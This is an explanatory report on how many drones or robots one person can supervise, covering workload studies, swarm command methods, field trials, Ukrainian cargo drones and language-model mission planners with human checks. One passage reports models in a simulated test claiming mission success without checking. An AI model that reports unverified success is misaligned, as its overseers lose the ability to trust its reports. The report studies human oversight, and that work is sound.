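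Sensors might warn that an operator is overloaded while it is happening, which a questionnaire at the end of a shift can't do. In *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) combined heart rate, breathing, eye movements, voice and muscle activity into a workload estimate from 0 to 100. They classed anything below 20 as too little workload and 60 or above as too much.

Researchers have also tried to measure workload from the brain's electrical activity. *Workload analysis of pilot steep turn maneuvers using SR20 aircraft* reviews several experiments, mostly in flight simulators, in which software classified pilots' mental states correctly about 75 to 86 percent of the time. One program was 83 percent accurate on different pilots, which means it was wrong about one time in six. That may be accurate enough to compare two control stations over many hours, but it is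 a poor basis for taking drones away from an operator in the middle of a decision.

Cummings and Mitchell point out that boredom, as well as overload, can reduce an operator's situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. An operator whose drones need help once an hour may therefore be slow to notice when one does. A moderate workload score doesn't rule this out, because it measures effort and not whether the operator is looking at the right thing.

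To measure awareness itself, researchers can stop a simulation without warning, hide the screen and ask what was going on.

### Two recent experiments with opposite results

In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) used this method with six experienced drone pilots who inspected simulated buildings. The pilots wore headsets that showed a miniature model of the city and the drones in it. They had to relaunch drones after charging, take over any drone that lost its satellite position, and send drones to other walls when that would speed up the inspection. A version of the fan-out formula gave a limit of 10.6 drones, so the researchers tested fleets of 5, 10 and 15.

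| Result | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the drones' status (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Workload on the Bedford scale (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Inspection points covered by the whole fleet | 198 | 382 | about 480 |

The pilots were much less aware of which drones had stopped, why, and which would stop next when they had 10 drones than when they had 5, although the formula put 10 within the limit. The fleet still covered more ground with every increase in its size. A company that measured only how much wall was inspected would therefore choose 15 drones, and would have no sign that its pilots had lost track of the drones' condition.

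With five drones, the pilots had time to improve routes and take manual control, but with 15 they mostly left the drones alone and responded to alarms. One said that in the real world five would be comfortable and "10 will be pushing it". Six pilots are too few for precise figures, and each test lasted only seven minutes. The simulation also left out the delays and poor video of real flights, which is why Xu and colleagues treat 10.6 as an upper limit.

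Adams and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion. They tested six pilots who supervise Wing's delivery drones, using the company's own control station and simulator. Each pilot worked for an hour with about 30 drones in the air and for another hour with an average of 76. Crewed aircraft came near the drones, and the weather report worsened. The number of drones did not significantly affect workload, which generally stayed within the normal range. The pilots' situation awareness was good.

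The researchers also used a computer model to predict the workload for the average number of drones that the pilots had in the air. A common model of workload adds the same amount for each drone. They thought this too pessimistic for people who mainly scan a display, and used a logarithmic formula instead:

workload = a × (1 + 0.5 × ln n)

Here, *a* is the workload of watching one drone, *n* is the number of drones and ln is the natural logarithm. Under this formula, going from 28 to 76 drones raises the workload of watching them by only about 19 percent. The full model still predicted overload in both conditions, but the sensor data generally did not show it.

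The experiment by Adams and colleagues shows that supervising 76 drones need not be more tiring than supervising 30 if the drones operate autonomously. But they go too far when they write that their results "debunk the traditional theory" that more drones impair the pilot's performance. A real effect could easily fail to reach significance with six people, and all of them worked with the larger fleet second, after an hour's practice. A few pilots also failed to suspend flights in time after the weather changed, probably because they hadn't noticed the new report.

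The two experiments gave people very different work. Each additional drone in the building inspection brought more launches, faults and decisions about routes. Wing's drones responded to most events without help, and the pilot watched the airspace and the weather, which are much the same for 30 drones as for 76. When the weather turned bad, the pilot could suspend all flights at once. Adams told a meeting at NASA's Langley Research Center that the need to communicate affected workload and performance more than the number of drones did, according to Aptima's *m:N Working Group Meeting Summary* (2025). Samantha Emerson, a scientist at Aptima who leads related work for NASA, told DroneLife (2026) that the density of other air traffic and the size of the area matter too.

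The operator over the villages is more like the building inspectors than like Wing's pilots, because each additional drone sends reports that someone has to judge one by one. Better autopilots could bring the flying close to Wing's standard without reducing the work of judging those reports.

### When the number changes during a mission

Most experiments keep the number of machines fixed, but real fleets lose drones to crashes and flat batteries and gain reinforcements. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) tested how such changes affect the person watching. Across two online studies, 34 participants watched seven-second clips of a group of simulated drones in four colours flying across a map. In each clip, one drone vanished after two to four seconds. Participants then reported its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7.

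In one study, 16 people watched clips showing 4 to 20 drones, and the number changed by at most two from one clip to the next. In the other, 18 people watched clips showing 8 to 24 drones, and the number changed by up to 16. The researchers compared each rating with ratings of the same number of drones when the previous clip had also shown that number.

After a small reduction in the number of drones, workload tended to stay raised, so 12 drones could seem more demanding after a clip with 14 than after another clip with 12. People handled small increases more easily, and rated 12 drones after 10 as no harder than 12 after 12, or even as easier. The effect of a reduction was clear only for changes of two drones, while the benefit of a gradual increase also appeared with changes of four. Neither effect appeared in the ratings when the number changed by eight or more. Hunt and colleagues suspect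 that a large change makes people start afresh.

They suggest that designers add drones in small steps and use large changes to clear the lingering effort. The second suggestion seems sensible only for reductions. When the number of drones changed by eight, people became less accurate after increases and more accurate after reductions, and some participants described large increases as stressful or said they panicked. The results imply that an operator who loses two of 14 drones over the villages may not feel much relief at first, so a formula that uses only the current number of drones would underestimate their workload.

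A monitoring task like this can show how well people track many moving objects and whether their effort depends on what they watched a moment earlier, but not how many drones a person can control. The participants gave no commands and faced no consequences for mistakes, and a seven-second clip is too short for boredom to set in as it might on a long shift. They also had to know only the missing drone's colour. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that software can do most such monitoring, and that real operators would spend more time assigning tasks and dealing with unfamiliar problems. To find the limit for the villages, researchers would have to give people ambiguous reports to judge and count their wrong approvals as the fleet grew.

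## Giving orders to a group instead of to each machine

Fan-out calculations assume that the operator serves machines one at a time, which limits how many one person can direct. A single order to the whole group could avoid that limit if giving it takes no more effort as the group grows.

### How the operator's effort grows

*Human Interaction with Robot Swarms* (Kolling, Walker and colleagues, 2015) sorts tasks by how the operator's effort grows with the number of machines. For some orders, the effort stays constant. Drawing a search area on a map takes the same work for 5 drones as for 50, if the drones avoid one another on their own. For other orders, it grows in proportion to the number of machines, as when a person must authorise each use of a weapon separately. Effort grows faster than the number of machines when the operator must also manage how they affect one another, as when several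 robots push the same box under manual control. If the operator of the drones over the villages had to prevent collisions personally, they would have to watch 190 pairs with 20 drones and 780 pairs with 40.

Real missions mix these kinds of work. An operator may send all 20 drones to the right district with one drawing, but 40 drones would still send back twice as many reports to judge. Operators also tend to split a group because different places have different needs. Kolling and colleagues point out that fan-out then applies to the subgroups. The cautious formula allowed one person to fly four drones over the villages. If a subgroup of five needed no more attention than a single drone, the same person could fly all 20 in four subgroups. That condition is hard to meet, and it fails if the subgroups get in each other's way.

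Researchers more often assume than test that directing more robots takes no more effort. *Fluidic Body* (2026) describes a controller in which a person's hand moves a simulated fluid and the fluid carries the robots along. In virtual reality, 17 people completed a transport task faster and reported a lower workload than with a rival method. In principle the hand does the same work for any number of robots, but every test used 16, so the paper does not prove this.

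### What the operator decides and what drops out of sight

A play is a prepared group manoeuvre that the operator calls up with one command and can adjust. The operator might choose a road search, mark the road and set a height. The software then picks the drones, plots their paths and keeps them apart. DARPA's field trials relied on plays. *Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a study for UNIDIR, compares a library of such behaviours to an army's standing procedures, which make responses fairly predictable but don't cover situations nobody foresaw. The operator knows which play is running, but may not know why one drone has turned back or notice that the play no longer suits the road.

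Even choosing between two behaviours takes practice. In an experiment that Kolling and colleagues describe, people had to decide whether simulated robots would cover more of a cluttered area by spreading out or by gathering. They chose correctly about 60 percent of the time at first and 80 percent after 50 attempts.

Marking an area leaves more to the software. In *A Game Benchmark for Real-Time Human-Swarm Control*, Meyer, Pinosky and colleagues (2022) let players paint regions on a touchscreen that attract or repel the drones. Each drone plans its own path so that the group spends its time where the player wants it. The same painting worked for 6, 12 and 24 simulated drones, and any drone could take any other's place. The operator therefore decides how to divide the drones' time across the district, but not which drone looks at which farm, or when. Lost drones are also harder to notice.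 If 10 of the 20 drones over the villages crashed, the rest would still follow the painting, but each village would get about half as many visits.

Planners have to get used to giving orders to a group. When the US Air Force began testing Perdix, a group of 103 small drones that chose their own paths in flight, somebody asked for a flight plan for each drone. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli report that planners had to learn to think "you need a box" instead.

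Saffre and colleagues consider steering a lead drone suitable for short manoeuvres, but they think marking a region works better for patrols that last hours or days. The followers may recognise the leader and copy its direction, or treat it as an ordinary neighbour that sways them only slightly. In the studies that Kolling and colleagues reviewed, operators generally had better control when the followers recognised the leader, but the subtler influence worked better when the robots' sensors made large errors. An operator who watches the leader's video has to guess what is happening at the back of the group. On a wide turn, the last drones may cross a village that the leader avoided.

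Some people don't want to give up direct steering. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), 24 participants moved a swarm through a helper robot, which they either steered themselves or directed with ready-made shepherding commands. The commands needed less continuous attention, and 14 participants preferred them. The other 10 preferred steering, including one who said, "I like to have control over the agent at all times".

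Changing the group's rules is the least direct method. In one model of animal groups, each individual moves away from very close neighbours, lines up with those somewhat farther off and approaches distant ones. Changing the three distances can turn a loose crowd into a rotating ring or a flock flying in parallel. The operator chooses the numbers, but the behaviour results from how the machines react to one another, so the connection is hard to see from the control station. Saffre and colleagues' two drones, for example, swung more widely when they accelerated more gently. Designers usually set such numbers before a mission, and Kolling and colleagues found hardly any tests in which operators changed them during one.

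Software can also divide a list of tasks among the drones. The operator names the tasks, and the drones bid for them or vote on which drone does what. They can do this even without contact with the operator. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli give a military example in which a person chooses a target and authorises the swarm to attack, and the swarm selects the drone by distance and payload. That selection can affect when and where a moving target is hit, so the person approves the target without knowing who will be near it when the drone strikes. If one drone could reach a moving lorry in 10 seconds and another in 40, the lorry would be 300 metres farther along the road when the slower one struck.

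Sometimes the operator has to pick out a single drone, perhaps to look under a tarpaulin from the side. Kolling and colleagues cite an experiment in which people could let robots spread out automatically or select some and send them to chosen points. Participants did best when they used both methods. Kolling and colleagues also warn that switching between levels of control may reduce situation awareness. An operator guiding one drone past the lorry sees little of the other 19 beyond the group's outline on the map.

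### Why waiting can be better than correcting

An engineer can know exactly what rules each machine follows and still be unable to predict what the group will do. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli found no general method for predicting a group's behaviour from those rules. Prediction is hard partly because each machine reacts mainly to its neighbours, so an order or an error takes time to spread through the group.

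In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012), 21 people each guided 40 simulated robots around a field to find hidden targets. The operator broadcast a direction, which each robot received with a random error. Each robot then changed its direction every two seconds to the average of its own and its neighbours' directions.

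Suppose four robots stand in a line and each senses only the ones next to it. The operator orders them to go north. Three do, but the first goes 40 degrees east of north.

| Averaging round | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Robot 3 | Robot 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40° | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| After 2 seconds | 20° | 13° | 0° | 0° |
| After 4 seconds | 17° | 11° | 4° | 0° |
| After 6 seconds | 14° | 11° | 5° | 2° |
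| Eventually | 8° | 8° | 8° | 8° |

The fourth robot reacts only after six seconds. The group eventually agrees on a direction 8 degrees off, although three of the four robots had understood the order correctly. If the operator sees the first robot veering away and repeats the order, all four may misread it, and the averaging starts over. Too many corrections can split a swarm into separate groups.

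A swarm can benefit from being left alone until it settles, an effect Walker and colleagues call "neglect benevolence". Fan-out calculations instead assume that an unattended machine's performance only gets worse.

In one experimental condition, commands took 10 seconds to reach the robot swarm and the picture took another 10 to come back. Operators waited to see results and gave 18 direction orders on average, compared with 28 when there was no delay. Waiting helped the robots stay better connected, but operators found fewer targets than they did without the delay, 16.7 instead of 19.9. When the display also predicted where the robots would be, operators gave 19 orders and found 18.9 targets, which was not significantly different from the number found without delay. A predictive display may therefore let operators do about as well with fewer orders.

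*Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues, 2014) later proved that the effect exists for a class of mathematically simple swarms and gave an algorithm for calculating the best moment to intervene. *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015) found that people can learn to approximate that moment, especially if the display shows how far the machines are from agreement.

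This complicates the operator's role as a fail-safe, because a swarm that is still settling may look just like one that is responding to the order incorrectly. The operator should leave the first alone and correct the second immediately, but with armed drones there may be no time to find out which it is. An order to halt can avoid the problem if it doesn't depend on the machines agreeing with one another. In Walker and colleagues' simulation, the stop command directed every robot to switch off its motors.

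### Steering up to 500 robots with one signal

In *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments*, Becker, Ertel and McLurkin (2014) studied robots that didn't coordinate at all. They were interested in microscopic robots, which are too small to carry much computing power. In their online games, every simulated robot received the same signal, so pressing an arrow key pushed them all in the same direction. Players completed more than 11,000 sessions.

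In one game, players steered between 1 and 500 robots to push a block through an S-shaped maze. Becker and colleagues expected more robots to be faster, but players finished fastest with about 130. The total pushing force was the same for every group size. The best number probably depends on the sizes of the robots, the block and the maze, but the game shows that an operator can use the same keys to control 500 robots as 130 and take longer.

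Another game varied what players could see. Those who saw only the group's average position and an oval showing how spread out the robots were finished faster than those who saw every robot. Early testers had found following 100 robots overwhelming. An outline around the whole group worked worst, because a single robot stuck behind an obstacle stretched it out of shape.

A simple display is therefore a good choice when only the block matters, but it would be a poor one over the villages, where the operator may need to notice a single drone circling the wrong house. The games also recorded only successful attempts, so the results leave out players who lost control and gave up.

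Players also had to build a small pyramid with 16 robots. Players who could only repel the robots from a point took about four times as long as those who could attract them. The goal and the number of robots were the same, so the type of command alone can greatly affect how long a task takes.

### One coordinator or many

A group order still has to become separate instructions for each machine. In a central design, one coordinator collects information from all the machines and assigns their work. In a distributed design, the machines divide the work among themselves. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli also describe a hierarchy, in which several leaders each direct a squad. A hierarchy may work better than a single coordinator when communication is disrupted, but passing orders down takes longer as the group grows.

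Central coordination is easier to oversee because the operator can inspect and change one plan, but an enemy who destroys the coordinator may cripple the whole group. Designers can have another machine take over, such as the one with the lowest tail number, but only if it has the necessary equipment. A distributed group can lose any machine and carry on, but the operator may be able to set only the goal, without knowing how the group will pursue it. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli conclude that no design is best at everything. An army might put survival first when it sends a swarm against air defences, and predictability first when it attacks less protected targets.

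Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich (2026), in *Centralized Control Architecture for Mission-Critical Unmanned x Systems Swarms*, favour central designs when failure could kill people. They rate three designs, including a hybrid that plans the mission centrally but leaves small decisions to the machines. The ratings summarise earlier research and are not measurements.

| Quality | Central | Distributed | Hybrid |
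|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | High | Medium | High |
| Tolerance of failures | Medium, with backups | High | High |
| Predictability | High | Low | Medium |
| Ease of involving a human | High | Low | Low |
| Adaptability | High | Low | High |
| Robustness of communication | Medium, with backups | High | High |

People can set limits for a distributed group of machines beforehand and review its actions afterwards, but they can hardly follow and correct dozens of local decisions as the machines make them.

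Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich's argument about survival is weaker. They write that central designs with backups tolerate failures better, but their own ratings put distributed designs ahead. They also recommend letting machines make their own decisions within broad limits as a safeguard, which makes the central design much like a hybrid. That similarity casts doubt on the hybrid's low rating for human involvement. Over the villages, a hybrid could leave the choice of targets to the operator and let the drones handle spacing and collisions. The operator would lose very little control, because swerving to avoid a collision doesn't need human approval.

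### Turning a sentence into a plan

Experts need time to prepare plays and rules. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can turn a spoken or written intention into a plan for a whole group, which is much of what the Pentagon wants from its orchestrator. But the plan may not match the intention or may not work, so it matters a great deal who or what checks it before the machines carry it out.

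*LLM2Swarm* (Strobel, Dorigo and Fritz, 2024) was an early attempt to do this with swarms. The system turned a written description into a control program and checked it in three steps. A simulator tested for coding errors, a person watched the simulated robots and described anything wrong, and a language model searched for security flaws. The person was hard to replace. When shown a video of robots wandering at random, ChatGPT-4o classified their behaviour as successful flocking. Models have improved greatly since then, but Strobel and colleagues also noted that the second check is usually impossible once a mission is under way.

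In *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (2025), the operator has to confirm every plan before it runs. The screen shows a short summary, the model's reasoning on request, and the code that the drones will execute. If the operator rejects the plan, perhaps because the wind has risen, the objection becomes a high-priority constraint on the model. The operator can therefore block a plan, but few rescue workers could audit code during an emergency, so most would probably approve plans based on the summary.

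The system in *UAVGENT* (2026) keeps checking the drones' positions after take-off. One language model converts the instruction into positions for the drones and stores a summary of what the user wants. A supervising model repeatedly compares the drones' positions with that summary and can correct errors, such as a drone straying from its formation. If the summary is wrong, the supervising model will still correct the drones to match it.

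*Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (Iannoli, Sciullo and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models from 2025, each commanding 10 simulated drones with no human intervention during the mission. The system automatically reminded a model if it tried to finish while drones were still in the air or claimed success without checking. The best model got its drones to form a star without collisions and land safely in 60 percent of runs, while two models never did. In another task, the drones collected readings from a field, and the model had to start irrigation if the average humidity was too low or the temperature too high. GPT-5.2 collected all the readings in nine of 10 runs but made the right decision in only four. Much stronger models have since appeared, so these success rates are out of date. The irrigation errors still matter because an operator who watched only the flying would have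 missed them.

A more rigorous check uses formal logic. *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) expresses a mission's rules as statements about order, for example that robots must rescue casualties before they fight major fires. Software works out which sequences of tasks obey the rules. A language model then breaks each task into steps, the operator can choose between alternatives or correct them, and another program assigns the steps to robots.

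In simulated emergencies at a chemical plant with 40 robots, this system completed 96 percent of its tasks, compared with 76 percent for the best competing system. The logic guarantees the order of the tasks, but not that the robots have recognised the scene correctly, so a rule that puts casualties first doesn't help if the software mistakes a casualty for debris. When Chen and colleagues removed the human check, the average number of finished tasks fell from 97.6 to 57.4.

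Chen and colleagues describe the operator's involvement as sparse, and it was 77 percent lower than with manual planning. Yet in one 11-minute simulation, a single operator made 140 inputs, about one every five seconds. The software did much of the planning, but the operator's most frequent job in that simulation was to identify and verify what the robots had found. In a trial with real robots, three operators shared eight machines.

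## What field trials and working fleets have shown

The operator who made 140 inputs in 11 minutes was directing simulated robots. Real robots also run out of battery, lose their connection and block one another, and someone has to notice. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) measured how hard two people worked while commanding large groups of real drones and ground robots in a mock town. They concluded that one person can supervise 100 such robots. The trial is good evidence that one trained person can keep dozens of real vehicles busy, but much weaker evidence that the same person could judge what the vehicles found.

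### About 90 vehicles in a mock town

The trial was part of OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a DARPA programme that held six field exercises at military sites for practising combat in towns. Adams and colleagues belonged to one of the two main teams. They collected their data at the last exercise, in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, a US Army base.

Their team used small commercial drones and ground robots that cost between about $750 and $3,900 each. On the main days, the team prepared 81 to 93 vehicles and added simulated ones, which appeared beside the real ones on the commander's display. Adams and colleagues call the group a swarm, but a central program called the dispatcher relayed the orders and could choose which vehicles to use, so the group was closer to a fleet with one coordinator.

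The commander worked in a room with no view of the vehicles, wearing a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town. The team had divided each mission into phases in advance, typically surveying buildings for information, then locating an important target, then securing it. The commander started each phase, or part of one, with a signal. If something unexpected happened, the commander could call a play, such as surveying a particular building, and either let the dispatcher pick suitable vehicles nearby or name them individually. The vehicles planned their own routes, and a drone with a low battery could hand its task to another.

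Printed square codes stood in for everything the vehicles had to find, including civilians, enemies, explosives and clues. A vehicle's camera read the code, and software looked up what it meant. Some of the "enemies" could disable a vehicle by Bluetooth, and it couldn't rejoin the mission until it was revived. So many vehicles dropped out early that someone had to walk through the launch area with a Bluetooth device and revive the drones in batches.

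### How the researchers arrived at yes

As in the later test of Wing's pilots, software estimated the commander's workload on a scale from 0 to 100, with 60 or more counting as overload. It produced an estimate every five seconds from the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, as well as the noise in the room. About every 10 minutes, an experimenter also asked the commander to rate workload, stress and fatigue.

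Adams and colleagues collected 12,181 usable workload estimates over 12 shifts, covering about 17 hours. Of these, 377 (3.1 percent) were in the overload range, for a total of 31 minutes. (They report 3.2 percent, apparently because they divided by the number of normal estimates.) The longest unbroken period of overload lasted four and a quarter minutes. No estimate fell in the underload range, and the commanders' own workload ratings averaged only 33 out of 100.

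Adams and colleagues argue from this that the commanders completed their missions with a manageable workload, and that one person can therefore supervise 100 robots. Both the figure of 100 and the claim that the missions were completed need some qualification.

On 16 November, one commander had 91 real vehicles ready and launched 74 different ones in the first 35 minutes. The team then added 30 simulated vehicles, and the commander used a total of 103 vehicles over the two-hour shift. Far fewer may have been working at any one moment, because the drones' batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes and the "enemies" disabled many vehicles. The next day, the same commander had more than 100 vehicles carrying out tasks at once, but they were all simulated. They couldn't block one another, and they carried out their orders automatically. The largest real fleet, with 140 vehicles in the launch area,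 had two commanders, who divided their part of the town between them.

One person therefore supervised several dozen real vehicles, which is still impressive. The research was publicized less carefully. Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* describes up to 250 vehicles deployed at the same time, more than the team listed for any shift in the November trial.

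Adams and colleagues publish no score for how well each mission went, so readers can't tell how many targets the fleet missed or whether a commander with half as many vehicles would have done better.

### Overload did not follow the number of vehicles

The largest fleets did not produce the most overload, as a selection of the shifts shows, so fleet size was probably not the main cause.

| Shift in November 2021 | Commander | Vehicles prepared | Estimates in overload |
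|---|---|---|---|
| 11th, 15:00 | First | 26 simulated | 9.5% |
| 11th, 16:30 | Second | 26 simulated | None |
| 14th, 08:00 | First | About 90 real, plus simulated | 0.5% |
| 16th, 10:00 | Second | 91 real, 30 simulated | 7.7% |
| 17th, 12:00 | Second | 81 to 118 real, up to 125 simulated | 6.1% |
| 18th, 10:00 | Second | 27 real | 2.3% |
| 18th, 13:30 | Both, first measured | 140 real, 50 simulated | None |

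The highest share of overload came from a shift with 26 simulated vehicles, run in a hotel conference room because of rain. The other commander directed the same number later that afternoon and was never overloaded. Something other than the number of vehicles clearly mattered more, but the table covers too few shifts, and only two commanders, to show that the number doesn't matter.

More than half of all the overload occurred in the shifts that began at 10:00 on the 16th and at noon on the 17th. Important guests visited during the first of these shifts, and the team wanted every vehicle out at once. When many vehicles set off together, they get in one another's way. The commander would normally have waited for the vehicles to resolve this on their own, but intervened early with the guests watching. During the 35-minute visit, 16 percent of the workload estimates were in the overload range.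 The longest spell of overload in that shift came after the guests had left, while the commander was trying to work out how many vehicles were still active, how many the "enemies" had disabled and how many needed new batteries.

The following day, strong wind and a failing data network caused the trouble. The longest overload of the trial came when no large group was in the air. The team had just restarted the system with 30 simulated vehicles, and the commander was trying to issue orders while the faults continued. Half an hour later, the same commander directed more than 100 simulated vehicles and mostly stayed within the normal range.

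Later in that shift, the commander launched real vehicles but received no updates on their positions. Almost immediately, drones of one older model began to fall out of the sky, probably because of the wind. The commander couldn't order the rest home until the display was working again, and began to do so six minutes after the launch. The workload estimates rose during this period, but the commander's inability to stop the drones mattered more.

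The other commander said the team was "flying blind" during a similar failure, when the positions on the display were at least half a minute out of date. The team knew the display was wrong but kept sending orders.

### Where the effort went

Both commanders found it hard to pick vehicles individually, which was slow and easy to get wrong. One said it left no attention for anything else. They had to do this whenever they couldn't rely on the dispatcher's choice. In one shift, the dispatcher mixed real and simulated drones, so a commander had to pick out the simulated ones by hand. The commander knew that launching a real one by mistake could endanger people on the ground, and recalled feeling "red lined".

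Starting a prepared plan took little effort, but one commander found it nerve-racking because a single wrong signal could have serious consequences and there was no real way to amend the plan once it was running. The commander had to issue separate orders to respond to anything new.

The commanders had the least to do when they were carrying out decisions the team had made beforehand, and the most when they were making new ones. One person could run so many vehicles partly because the important choices were made before the mission. That is a legitimate way to control a fleet, provided that the planners foresaw what the fleet would encounter. Where they didn't, the commander had to use the slow method, which doesn't scale to 90 vehicles.

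### How much to trust the 3 percent

Both commanders had worked on the project since 2017 and used the virtual-reality station for three to eight hours a week. Adams and colleagues say they had to use members of the team because of the cost, the danger and the unfinished technology. The trial therefore shows what experts can do, and a soldier with a few days' training might do much worse.

The workload estimate also lacks a measurement of visual workload, because the researchers couldn't fit an eye tracker under the headset. They instead added an average value from an earlier model of one person supervising one drone, so this part of the estimate stayed the same whether the display showed 10 vehicles or 90. One commander considered vision the largest part of the job, at 35 percent of the total. The estimates may well be too low for the busiest moments. Adding a constant also makes very low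 scores less likely, so the lack of estimates in the lowest range is poor evidence that the commanders were never bored.

Other errors push the estimates up. Stress raises heart and breathing rates, which the software partly counted as physical work. During the longest overload on 16 November, it gave the commander a physical workload of about 63, far more than their exertion could explain. The overall estimate was only just above the threshold, so without this error the period might not have counted as overload. The commander's own rating at the time was 39.

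Equipment failures add to the uncertainty, and the true share of overload could be higher or lower than 3 percent. The noise meter kept stopping, and the researchers replaced its missing readings with random values based on the good ones. Some shifts also had no usable speech recordings. The estimates tended to rise when the commanders were composing orders, looking for lost vehicles or dealing with faults. This finding is more reliable because the logs and the commanders' accounts also support it.

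### One commander, but not one person

Only one person normally gave orders to the fleet, but many others kept it running. Someone else operated the dispatcher, and team members swapped batteries, repaired vehicles and watched for danger in the field. Those watching for danger could warn the commander by walkie-talkie, with the experimenter relaying their messages.

A member of the team also told the commander which plan or play to start, such as surveying a particular building, so the commander was then carrying out someone else's decision. Both commanders said these conversations added to their workload, and one singled out a colleague who switched rapidly between asking for information and asking for new orders.

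Another OFFSET team divided the work formally. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes five roles: a commander, an operator, an engineer who looked after the vehicles' condition, a field operations officer and support staff. The commander set the objectives and changed the plan as the mission developed, but didn't command the vehicles directly. The operator turned the plan into orders and reported back. Armies already divide control in a similar way between a headquarters and the people who carry out its orders, and this may be safer than giving one person both jobs. But "one person for 90 vehicles" counts only the person who gives the commands, so an army that wants to save soldiers has to count the rest of the team as well.

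The day with two commanders suggests that sharing a fleet is another way to spread the work. The first commander, whose workload the team measured, was not overloaded and said that sharing had made the job easier. The second felt busier than usual, partly because the two had to talk more and partly because it was sometimes unclear which of them had caused an event near the boundary. Sharing a fleet can therefore add the task of keeping track of the other commander. Faulty communications kept many of the vehicles from flying that day, so this was not a demanding test.

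### What the commander did not have to judge

The most important difference between the trial and the drone flights over the villages is that the trial used printed codes to represent civilians and enemies. When software read a code correctly, there was no doubt which of the two it stood for, so nobody had to study a blurred picture of a tarpaulin. Reading a code could also trigger a vehicle's response without further action by the commander.

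In the village example, judging reports from 20 drones takes 50 seconds of every minute. The OFFSET commanders had almost none of this work, so their workload doesn't show how many armed drones one person could supervise responsibly. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary image recognition would make more mistakes, and that showing the software's confidence in each result might add to the commander's work, though they can't say by how much.

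Live video might help a person check a result, but in earlier exercises the programme had found it of little use outdoors, because the pictures were poor, the network had little capacity and vehicles often lost contact. Inside buildings there was no connection. Even a few good feeds would take up attention that the commanders had used for other things.

The system's designers also assumed that the commander would be close to the fighting and have fast, reliable links. The trial showed what happens when that assumption fails, even without an enemy trying to interfere.

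None of this makes the "yes" wrong, but it answers a narrower question than the title suggests, namely whether a trained person can launch, direct and recover a large mixed fleet while software handles steering and recognition. Whether the same person could properly consider each use of force remains untested.

### Cargo drones at the front in Ukraine

According to Defense One (2026), Ukraine sent more than a million drones to its front-line units in 2025, and those units operated them one at a time. Some units have since begun to fly cargo drones in groups. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026), the operator marks an area on a map, and software calculates routes for the whole group that avoid collisions. The drones take off one after another and fly to their destination autonomously, without satellite navigation. The operator can switch between them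 with a click in a single interface and steers by hand only in the last minutes of the mission.

The system therefore combines two older arrangements. The operator supervises a fleet on planned routes for most of the flight, then steers the drones one at a time at the end. This final stage limits how many deliveries one person can make, however well the drones fly on their own. If each drone needs three minutes of manual control, one operator can complete at most 20 deliveries an hour, regardless of fleet size. If two drones arrive together, one has to wait. Staggering launches should help to space out arrivals.

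The ministry reports that the Da Vinci Wolves, a battalion among the first to use the system regularly, doubled its deliveries within a month. This is plausible if a 20-minute trip had previously kept an operator busy throughout, since that person could have made only three an hour. But the ministry doesn't say how many drones were in a group, how many deliveries the battalion made before and after, or how many drones it lost. The battalion may also have received more drones or had better weather that month. This official claim is more relevant to war than a trial with printed codes because it concerns a system in use, but it doesn't measure what one person can do.

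The manual stage is the most relevant feature for human control because it lets the operator focus on one drone when its surroundings matter most, for instance to see whether the right people are waiting for the cargo. An army that divided the work the same way for attacks could keep a person's judgement in each one, but each operator could carry out fewer strikes, and the communications link would have to work during those final minutes. The ministry describes only cargo flights, where a mistake usually means losing a load of supplies.

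### The Pentagon's orchestrator has yet to publish results

The Pentagon's orchestrator is more ambitious because it is meant for different kinds of vehicles in the air, at sea and on land. DIU opened the competition on 13 January 2026 and gave companies until 25 January to apply. It planned increasingly difficult rounds and said it would eliminate any company that failed one. Those that succeeded could move straight to further contracts.

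Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who leads the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, said that the human, as "the ethical decision maker", must always clearly understand what the system is doing and why. He also said he wanted to use the system to act faster and overwhelm adversaries. These aims can conflict because understanding takes time. A company's fleet could respond very quickly to orders in a test while its operator has only a vague idea of what the fleet is doing.

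Little is public about how the companies approach this. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026), two defence companies in the competition planned to use OpenAI's technology. Unnamed sources said that it would only translate commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions, and would not operate the drones, integrate weapons or authorise targets. Even without authority over targets, software that translates orders can influence which vehicles become targets. If a commander says "watch the road north of the river and stop anything heading for the bridge", whoever or whatever translates the order has to decide which road is meant, what counts as heading for the bridge, and what the drones may do to stop a vehicle.

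Google withdrew from the competition in February, although its proposal had been successful. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that the decision followed an internal ethics review.

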